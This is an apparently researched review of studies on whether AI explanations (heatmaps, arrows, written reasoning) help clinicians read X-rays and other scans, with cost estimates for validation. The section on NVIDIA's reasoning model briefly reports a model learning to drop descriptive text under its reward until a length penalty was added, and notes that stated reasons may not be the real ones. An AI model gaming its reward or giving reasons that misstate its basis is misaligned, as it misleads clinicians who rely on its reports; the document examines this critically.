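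A judge may also be reliable for only some qualities. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of invented findings in AI readings of chest X-rays, checked its judge against 250 human annotations and used a second model to look for bias towards text generated by the judge's own model.

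Researchers can use such a sample to correct a judge's average score:

corrected average = judge's average on everything + (radiologists' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose a judge's scores for 5,000 explanations average 4.3. On a random 250 of them, the judge's scores average 4.4 and the radiologists' scores average 3.9. The corrected average for the full set is 4.3 + (3.9 − 4.4) = 3.8. Two radiologists who each spend two minutes on every explanation need a combined 17 hours for the sample, compared with 333 hours for the full set. The correction doesn't show which explanations the judge scored wrongly, so it is unsuitable for choosing which ones to show doctors.

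A language model could also act as a simulated reader, diagnosing X-rays with and without an explanation, but Sharma and colleagues' data suggest caution. Three AI models disagreed with one another about as often as radiologists did overall (33.8% against 31.8%), but the rates differed widely for some findings. For pneumothorax, disagreement was 20.9% among the models and 37.6% among radiologists. For atelectasis, it was 52.9% and 30.8%. Although the comparison is rough because the models and radiologists read different X-rays, it suggests that simulated readers could make a contentious finding look settled. They are useful for trying out the software and the analysis before a study, but only experiments with people can establish how often radiologists follow wrong advice.

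### Testing in stages

Suppose a developer has eight explanation methods. Testing them all in one reader study, along with one condition with no AI and one with only the AI's answer, would take 20 × 60 × 10 × 2 minutes, or 400 hours, and cost $80,800. A staged plan reserves most of the expert time for methods that pass cheaper tests. The number of methods that pass each stage is hypothetical.

| Stage | Methods tested | Radiologists' time | Cost of that time | Reason to drop a method |
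|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 8 | None | None | The explanation does not depend on the model |
| Lay test of the display | 5 | None | None | People misunderstand what it shows |
| Three radiologists check 50 explanations per method | 4 | 20 hours | $4,000 | It often misstates what is on the image |
| Reader study with 20 readers and 60 cases | 2 | 160 hours | $32,300 | It does not improve on the answer alone |

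This plan takes 180 hours and costs about $36,400. If the three radiologists find that a faithful heatmap highlights chest tubes, the developer should fix the model rather than drop the heatmap method.

However, the early tests may discard explanations that would have helped. A developer who chose between the meal explanations by asking the people making the decisions which they preferred would have rejected the one that showed similar meals, even though it exposed more of the AI's errors. Small losses at each stage also add up. If each of three early stages keeps 90% of the useful methods, and their mistakes are independent, only 73% reach the reader study.

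The developer can limit this risk by matching each test to the explanation's purpose. A heatmap that doesn't depend on the model can't show a radiologist that the model relies on chest tubes, so the developer can safely drop it if it was meant to do that. If it was meant to prompt a second look at the image, it might still help, and failing the software test is a weaker reason to drop it. Low overlap with radiologists' marks or low popularity alone shouldn't rule out a method.

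The developer can also include one randomly chosen rejected method in the reader study, which adds 40 hours, or $8,100. If it helps radiologists as much as the methods that passed, the early tests may be selecting for the wrong qualities. One rejected method is weak evidence, but many such studies would help show which inexpensive tests predict performance on real tasks, a question Doshi-Velez and Kim left open.

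## What happened when clinicians read with marks on the image

Several research groups have compared an AI's answer on its own with the same answer plus a heatmap, arrow or other mark on the image. Marks made clinicians more accurate in some of these experiments, mainly because clinicians accepted more of the AI's correct answers. There is little evidence that marks help them notice when the AI is wrong.

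### Fewer false alarms, but no more lesions found

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest benefit on chest X-rays. The study analysed the answers of 113 US radiologists with an average of 13.5 years' experience. Each radiologist looked at the same 50 X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions, and decided whether each X-ray showed any.

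The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to two groups. One group saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each X-ray, where a score below 90 indicated a possible lesion. The other group saw the same score and a heatmap. Both groups knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

The main outcome was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist identified and the share of clear X-rays that they called clear. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because someone who called all 50 X-rays clear would have had an accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

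| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions identified | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Clear X-rays called clear | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 42.3% | 49.2% | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups identified the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from the clear X-rays. On the 43 clear X-rays, the average radiologist raised about 14 false alarms with the score alone and about 10 with the heatmap. The figures in the row for clear X-rays are calculated from the two rows above it (for the score alone, 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8).

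Radiologists in both groups found more lesions than the AI but also raised far more false alarms. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary CT scan. The heatmaps may therefore have helped mostly by reassuring radiologists about healthy patients. That could spare some patients a scan, which is a different benefit from finding cancers that radiologists would have missed.

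The researchers predicted that heatmaps would help radiologists both accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. With heatmaps, radiologists did follow correct answers more often, by 9.7 percentage points, but they also followed wrong answers more often, by 6.9 points. The second figure is very uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays (two missed lesions and three false alarms).

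If the heatmaps only made the AI more persuasive, the pattern would be much the same. Accuracy would still rise because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

The same team ran a second experiment in a Siemens factory, where heatmaps did help people catch the AI's mistakes. Forty-eight workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Those with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, against 88.6% for those with the score alone. They also rejected 96.9% of the AI's wrong answers, against 86.4%. A highlighted spot is easier to judge on a circuit board, where a worker can usually see whether a component is missing, than on an X-ray, where a radiologist may still not know whether a shadow is a lesion.

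### Arrows beside correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether marks help less experienced readers more. The researchers recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a brief patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Arrows pointed to the evidence on four of the X-rays, chosen at random for each doctor.

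Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. In fact, a senior radiologist on the research team had prepared all the advice and placed all the arrows, and every diagnosis it gave was correct.

The researchers left out two X-rays, one because it was normal and had nothing to point at, and the other because a technical problem had kept the arrows off it. On the remaining six, arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (*p* = 0.120).

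The paper concludes that non-radiologists benefit, but it doesn't establish that they benefit more than radiologists. The result was statistically significant only for non-radiologists, but the two groups' results differ by only about two points, and the main analysis did not test that difference. Both groups were also smaller than planned. Radiologists had less room to improve, since they were right 94.6% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

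A more basic problem is that the study counted doctors' answers as correct when they said they agreed with the suggested diagnosis. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease or only made them more willing to agree.

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their participants relied heavily on the advice. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect the participants in this later study would have failed too.

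### Following wrong advice

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) did include wrong advice. In this study, 92 radiologists gave each breast in 15 mammograms a BI-RADS score, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, for a total of 2,760 scores. The radiologists believed that a real AI was helping them, but the researchers had invented its 30 suggestions and made eight of them wrong, six by one point and two by two points.

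One group could open no explanations, a second could open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and rated the features. Four other groups could open both explanations. Beforehand, one of these groups watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, one watched a video about its weaknesses, one watched a video about both, and one watched no video.

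Radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors.

The 50-point gap probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI's wrong suggestions were always for the same breasts, which may have been harder to score, and no group worked without the AI. But the suggestions very likely had some effect, because the radiologists made their largest errors on the two breasts where the AI was two points off.

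The lack of a difference between explanations is weaker evidence than 2,760 scores might suggest. If the 92 radiologists were spread evenly over the seven groups, each group had about 13. If their average scores also varied as much as those of the radiologists in the lung lesion experiment, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, so a true gain of 4.7 points would usually go undetected.

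The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they had access to them, most often before they looked at the AI's suggestion. But they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether the chart would help someone who read it.

Radiologists needed a way to tell which of the AI's suggestions to doubt. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, partly because most suggestions were correct, so encouraging them to distrust the AI would not have been a simple solution.

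An explanation should be most useful for this when the model relies on a shortcut and the heatmap shows it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested such a situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) had caused each patient's breathing failure. They had the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results as well as the chest X-ray.

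Participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. About half of the participants also saw explanations on the image. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

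| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A benefit of 7.2 points would undo almost two thirds of the harm, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. But it makes it unlikely that these explanations would have prevented most of the harm.

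This is a serious problem for the idea that clinicians will recognise a shortcut from a faithful but implausible heatmap. A developer who sees a heatmap over the bones can investigate whether the model is estimating age, but a clinician making a diagnosis has to notice the odd location, realise what it implies about the model and then discount the prediction. The heatmap helps only with the first step, because it doesn't show why the bones affected the prediction.

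Clinicians may not examine explanations more closely when they most need to. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### A heatmap before the answer

In most of these experiments, clinicians could see the AI's answer and its marks together, but *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) showed the marks before the answer. The participants were 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 students. Each was assigned three examinations of an arm or hand from a set of 21. They decided whether the images showed anything abnormal, looked again with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no answer with its confidence.

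The AI had done well on images like those used to train it but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. On the abnormal ones, the participants' accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the answer. Both changes were statistically significant.

Without the AI's answer, a highlight is ambiguous because it may mark either a suspected fracture or an area that led the AI to call the bone normal. The participants may also have lost confidence in a correct diagnosis when the heatmap highlighted something else. Students said the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of responses, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

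The experiment can't show that the AI caused every change, because all participants saw the two kinds of help in the same order and nobody reread the images without help. Viewing conditions were also poor, with about 43% of participants using a mobile phone, and unaided accuracy was only 52% across all examinations. Still, the fall on abnormal images is a reason not to assume that an unhelpful heatmap is harmless.

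### Speed and trust

Marks had little effect on reading speed in the experiments that measured it. Radiologists looking for lung lesions took about 10.7 seconds per X-ray with the score alone and 10.3 seconds with the heatmap, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the mammography experiment, radiologists averaged 1.3 minutes per mammogram, with no significant difference between groups.

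Trust is harder to summarise because researchers measured different things. Gaube and colleagues combined questions about agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the adviser again into one score from 1 to 7. Arrows raised this score by 0.24 points among non-radiologists and by a non-significant 0.11 among radiologists. The arrows hardly changed either group's confidence in its own diagnoses. Radiologists' confidence rose by 0.32 points when they believed the advice came from an AI instead of a colleague, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

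Stated trust can also fall while people continue to follow the AI. In the radiography experiment, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. This was reasonable, since the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. But its wrong advice still lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 among students.

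### What happened in an emergency department

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test in a working hospital, which took place during the first wave of COVID-19. The paper doesn't support the description given by Ud Din and colleagues, who say that 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses despite seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps.

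The program ran in two emergency departments in Southern California and analysed 1,855 chest X-rays in a month. The researchers surveyed 45 doctors (24 attending physicians and 21 residents) about 202 of them, asking whether the coloured overlay had contributed to their decisions. The doctors said yes for 41 of the 202 X-rays (20%).

| Decision that the overlay contributed to | Responses, of 41 |
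|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

Doctors could choose more than one answer. Several said the overlay had revealed faint abnormalities they had missed. Some also reported ordering a COVID-19 test because of the AI, and some of those tests were positive.

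These answers don't show that the overlay helped either. The researchers had no comparison group and did not record diagnoses before and after doctors saw the overlay. Doctors could decline the survey, so those who answered may have been unusually keen on the program or unusually critical of it. The effect on diagnosis wasn't measured but was probably small, since the final diagnosis was mentioned only six times in 202 responses.

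The overlay also differed from a Grad-CAM heatmap. Its colours showed the model's estimated probability of pneumonia at each point, so it displayed the model's output rather than explaining how the model produced it. The study is therefore not evidence that explanations fail in hospitals.

This correction weakens one of the review's main conclusions by leaving only two low-risk studies that compared diagnoses. The review's 51 studies also don't include the experiments on lung lesions, arrows, biased models or limb X-rays described above. The review's finding that heatmaps rarely improve diagnosis may still be right, but it rests on less evidence than it appears to.

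### Why the results differ

The five reading experiments differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | Readers | Who or what made the marks | Question for the reader | Share of advice that was wrong | Effect of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | AI | Is there a lesion? | 10% | Balanced accuracy up 4.7 points |
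| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, 117 other doctors | Radiologist | Is this diagnosis right? | None | Accuracy up 3.4 points (not significant) and 5.7 points |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists | Radiologist | How suspicious is each breast? | 27% | No significant difference |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | AI | Which disease is the cause? | Half the predictions came from biased models | No significant rescue from biased models |
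| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | AI | Is anything abnormal? | 43% | Accuracy on abnormal cases down 8.2 points |

Whether the marks were real or simulated doesn't explain the split. Marks from real models were followed by the clearest gain and the clearest loss, while simulated marks, made by radiologists, were followed by a modest gain and no detectable change. Simulated marks may still bias a test of wrong advice. A radiologist asked to justify a wrong answer will mark the most believable place, whereas a real model may highlight something absurd, so a drawn heatmap could make errors harder to spot than they would be in practice. But the results with the biased models, whose explanations did highlight irrelevant features, suggest that this difference may be small.

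Less experienced readers have more to gain from good advice and may be easier to mislead. Students in the radiography experiment changed their minds more often than qualified staff and lost more accuracy when the advice was wrong. But experienced radiologists also benefited from heatmaps when looking for lung lesions. In the factory task, untrained people recruited online gained 6.3 points, almost as much as the workers, who gained 7.7. A reader's expertise seems to matter less than whether they can check what the mark points to.

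**Error rate.** Even if heatmaps only make an AI more persuasive, they will help when it is usually right. In the lung lesion experiment, they raised accuracy by 9.7 points on X-rays with correct advice and lowered it by 6.9 points on those with wrong advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the overall change in ordinary accuracy is

9.7 × (1 − *e*) − 6.9 × *e*

By this calculation, the gain is about 8 points when 10% of the advice is wrong, 5 points at 27%, less than 3 points at 43% and zero at about 58%. The calculation assumes that both effects stay the same as the error rate changes, which is unlikely, and that a missed lesion and a false alarm are equally serious. But it shows that the error rate alone would not turn the benefit for lung lesions into the harm seen with limb X-rays.

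The best explanation may be that a mark shows a location, which matters more for some diagnoses than others. Lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, so knowing where to look can settle whether one is there. But a heatmap over a breast mass doesn't show whether a radiologist should score it 3 or 4, and a highlight on a cloudy lung does little to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure.

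Results from other kinds of scan partly fit this explanation. Heatmaps did not significantly help neurosurgeons grade brain tumours, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. The disappointing results for prostate MRI fit less well, because finding lesions, unlike grading tumours, depends on location. However, radiologists in one of those studies complained that the heatmaps marked the wrong places, which would make them less helpful for finding lesions.

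Researchers could test this explanation by showing radiologists the same heatmaps and varying only the question. One group would decide whether an abnormality was present, and another would decide what it was. If the heatmaps help by showing location, they should help the first group more.

Arrows helped radiologists most on the hardest X-ray, possibly because marks can do little to improve a diagnosis that nearly everyone already gets right. A harder set of cases would leave more room for marks to help, but also more room for harm, because uncertain readers have less reason of their own to reject a wrong answer.

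**Laboratory or hospital.** There is too little evidence from hospitals to tell whether the experimental results hold there. Participants in an experiment may work faster or with less information than usual. The radiologists looking for lung lesions took about 10 seconds per X-ray, less than half the time radiologists took to diagnose one in the *GazeVaLM* experiment. Someone in a hurry may rely more on a heatmap than they would at work.

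In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies set in real or nearly real clinical work. One, on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck, reported better diagnoses at three hospitals with an AI that explained its answers. The review doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI itself.

Hospitals also need to know what clinicians do after the diagnosis. Fewer false alarms about lung lesions would matter most if they led to fewer unnecessary CT scans. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports an online survey in which 231 doctors assessed 20 standardised cases and stated whether they would order a CT scan, before and after getting help from an AI. The paper's conclusion is that AI redirected the use of CT rather than reducing it. The survey tested the AI's help as a whole, so a similar experiment with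 and without marks would be needed to show whether explanations change which patients get a scan.

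## What happened when radiologists read with written reasoning

A heatmap shows only a location, but a written explanation of a pneumothorax can also name the pleural line and the missing lung markings beyond it. The radiologist can check the side and each sign against the image, then judge whether the signs justify the diagnosis.

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how their model, released by NVIDIA, wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. The written reason made the error obvious, whereas a heatmap centred on the drain would have left radiologists to work out why the drain mattered. The stated reason may still not be the real one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays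 with ones that had the opposite label, and four systems did not change about half of the answers they had originally got right.

Text can also be convincing when it is wrong, and the NVIDIA model's training helps explain why. Myronenko and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 100,000 hospital reports in the style of radiologists thinking aloud. In their published example, the original report mentions a small pneumothorax on the right but not where in the lung it is. The rewritten version puts it in the lower lobe and adds that the windpipe is clear and the ribs are normal, neither of which is in the original.

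The model learned from these texts and then practised on X-rays, with a reward for each attempt:

reward = (|*P* ∩ *T*| / |*P* ∪ *T*|) × *F* − *S*

*P* is the set of findings in the model's final answer and *T* is the set in the reference labels. *F* is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a penalty for text shorter than 400 tokens (words or word fragments). The formula doesn't check the reasoning, so it doesn't penalize a sentence about a pleural line that isn't there if the final list is correct. Myronenko and colleagues added the length penalty because the model had learned to skip describing normal anatomy once it had the list right. A radiologist may take a full, orderly description as a sign that the image was examined carefully, when the training rewarded its length.

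### Three kinds of written advice

The largest experiment on written reasoning in radiology used CT and MRI scans rather than X-rays. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to four groups. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, typing their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Each case included a short description of the patient and one or two images.

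One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, in one of three formats:

- **Standard output:** one diagnosis with little or no justification, averaging 63 words.
- **Ranked differential:** the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, averaging 209 words.
- **Chain of thought:** reasoning that leads to one diagnosis, averaging 189 words.

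| | Standard output | Ranked differential | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (80% counting all five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
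| Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the ranked differential (3.2 to 16.3). The groups found the advice about equally helpful, so one could not have predicted from their opinions which format led to the highest accuracy.

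The ranked differential did badly even though radiologists routinely reason by comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people feel that nothing is missing, so they stop thinking of alternatives. The gap between 80.0% and 30.4% probably exaggerates the effect of the format, because the two figures come from different sets of cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the differential, while its answer was wrong in four with the chain of thought. The radiologists also recorded only one diagnosis per case, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without help.

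### Did the reasoning cause the improvement?

Because the researchers assigned the formats at random, the 7.2-point advantage is evidence that the chain-of-thought output as a whole helped more than the standard output. The reasoning may not account for all of that advantage, because the chain-of-thought output was also right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the standard output.

One extra correct answer in the advice could account for about two fifths of the advantage, even if nobody read the reasoning. Suppose 90% of radiologists diagnose a case correctly after correct advice and 30% after wrong advice. Correcting the advice in one case out of 20 would then raise the group's average accuracy by 60/20 = 3 percentage points.

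Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference by keeping only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The reported percentages imply that only eight cases were left. On these, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the ranked differential. The chain of thought had no significant advantage. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless because, as the researchers point out, the restriction removes the cases where the advice could make the most difference, and a group that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve.

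In their other analysis, the researchers kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were then about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard output. This suggests that the reasoning itself helped, although GPT-4 got different cases right in different formats, and some of those cases may have been easier for radiologists.

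A further analysis adjusted for reading time and for the length of the advice and the answers. The advantage of written reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the standard output shrank to about 2.5. This may overcorrect, because if reasoning helps by making radiologists spend longer on a case, adjusting for time removes part of the benefit. Also, 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part didn't finish, and the groups may have lost different kinds of radiologist, which would bias the comparison.

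The evidence is weakest for the explanation that Spitzer and colleagues prefer, that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists detect the model's mistakes. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard output. Radiologists who saw short answers rejected these errors just as often, although an announcement from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers can foster misplaced confidence. When the chain of thought reached a correct diagnosis by faulty reasoning, 94.0% of radiologists' answers still matched the diagnosis. The radiologists may have recognised it themselves, but the faulty reasoning evidently didn't deter them.

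The chain of thought seems to have improved accuracy without making wrong answers more persuasive. If so, it worked better than heatmaps did in the lung lesion experiment, where radiologists followed both correct and wrong advice more often. But this evidence comes from four wrong diagnoses and 92 readings. A cleaner test would generate one chain of thought per case and show half the radiologists all of it and the other half only its last line, so that both groups get the same diagnoses.

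GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group it advised. So, as in the lung lesion experiment, radiologists' accuracy could have risen simply because they agreed with the AI more often.

### Text, heatmaps or both on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations on chest X-rays and made the AI wrong more often. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with some information about the patient. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants then judged whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

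Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The researchers varied the order and told them that each set came from a different AI, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. The text came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, so it sounded like a radiologist.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right, because an explanation can accurately describe a pale area in the lung and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating and by whether the suggestion was right, which gave four combinations. The table includes one of their examples of each.

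| | AI's finding was wrong | AI's finding was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | Revealing: poor reasons for a false atelectasis helped people reject it | Confusing: poor reasons for a real aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) made people doubt it |
| **More correct explanation** | Misleading: good reasons led people to accept bleeding in the lung that wasn't there | Convincing: good reasons helped people confirm a real pneumonia |

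Accuracy over all the X-rays did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated correct from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was among the more correct ones, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI if they had text than if they had no explanation.

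When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps. This advantage has the same cause as the harm. People tended to agree with a written explanation whether or not its content was sound, which helps when the AI is right.

Heatmaps made people more responsive to the quality of the explanation. A bad heatmap made them doubt the AI, and a good one made them trust it. Heatmaps therefore helped with revealing and convincing explanations but lowered accuracy by 4.9 points with the other two kinds. Combining text and heatmap worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, beating text alone by 7.1 points and heatmaps alone by 4.5 points. The paper reports the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. People may have used the heatmap to check the text, for example by seeing whether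 the highlighted area was the one the text described.

A developer can't show explanations only when their quality matches that of the advice, because the developer would need to know which advice is wrong. A more accurate description can therefore do harm if the model still reaches wrong conclusions. Most of these results were only just statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons.

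Participants nevertheless gave text the best average rank of the four conditions and heatmaps the worst. They estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, 39.6 with heatmaps and 36.0 with no explanation.

### Faster reports with NVIDIA's model

Myronenko and colleagues tested much longer reasoning, but with only two radiologists and 10 chest X-rays, eight of them abnormal. Both radiologists had more than 10 years' experience. They read each X-ray three times, with a short distraction between readings. They first dictated a report without AI, then saw the X-ray with a list of the abnormalities the model had found, and finally saw it with the full reasoning and a draft report they could copy and edit.

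Radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to finish a report on an abnormal X-ray without AI and about 2.5 minutes with the reasoning and draft. The time didn't differ for normal X-rays, because hospital systems already supply a template for a normal report. The radiologists rated their confidence roughly half a point higher on a five-point scale with the reasoning than with the list. They also said more firmly that they would re-examine an X-ray if the AI disagreed with them. In one case, the text drew attention to a displaced windpipe that a radiologist had overlooked.

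The comparison doesn't show that the reasoning produced these benefits. The radiologists saw the reasoning only on their third look at each X-ray, after they had already dictated a report on it. The draft report probably accounted for most of the time saved, since the radiologists complained that with a bare list they still had to locate and describe each finding. The right comparison would have been a list with a draft report but no reasoning.

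The effect on error checking is even less certain. The radiologists rated the reasoning highly for avoiding unsupported statements (about 4.7 out of 5), although in one case it mentioned a tube that wasn't there. They also agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but they might not have noticed if it had. The researchers did not report whether diagnoses became more accurate, and they were evaluating a model they had developed.

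### Better arguments for wrong answers

A newer experiment, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, directly tested how the quality of an argument affects radiologic diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, researchers at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers assess 100 chest cases that included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the readers first assessed every case without help, then saw a suggestion and its rationale from one of two randomly assigned models.

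GPT-5 suggested the correct diagnosis in 76% of cases, and the older GPT-4o in 27%. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the models, because GPT-5 worked from descriptions that radiologists had written, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images. GPT-4o's low accuracy gave the researchers many wrong suggestions to study.

Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). If a reader had a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise it to 42%. In one case, GPT-5 or GPT-4o described a chest wall tumour persuasively but named the wrong type, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another, a strong rationale for a fungal infection led all five readers to the correct diagnosis, which three had initially missed.

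The researchers did not randomly vary the quality of the rationales. A wrong diagnosis that is close to the truth is easier to argue for and harder to reject on its merits, so some of the effect may come from the diagnosis rather than the rationale. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

Experiments outside radiology also suggest that expertise protects people from being misled. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of skin images in which wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1% when it came with a written explanation and by 14.6% when it didn't. Primary care physicians were harder to mislead. Explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the answer alone did, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were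 right.

Giving people sources to check may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with general users. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time with an explanation, 21.8% with neither an explanation nor sources, and 31.8% with sources alone. Participants also took longer when they had sources, especially when the AI was wrong.

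In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that citations can also make errors more convincing. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, read an AI's answer with its citations, judge whether the citations supported it and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among physicians who were right at first and then saw a wrong AI answer, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when they thought no citation supported the AI's, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

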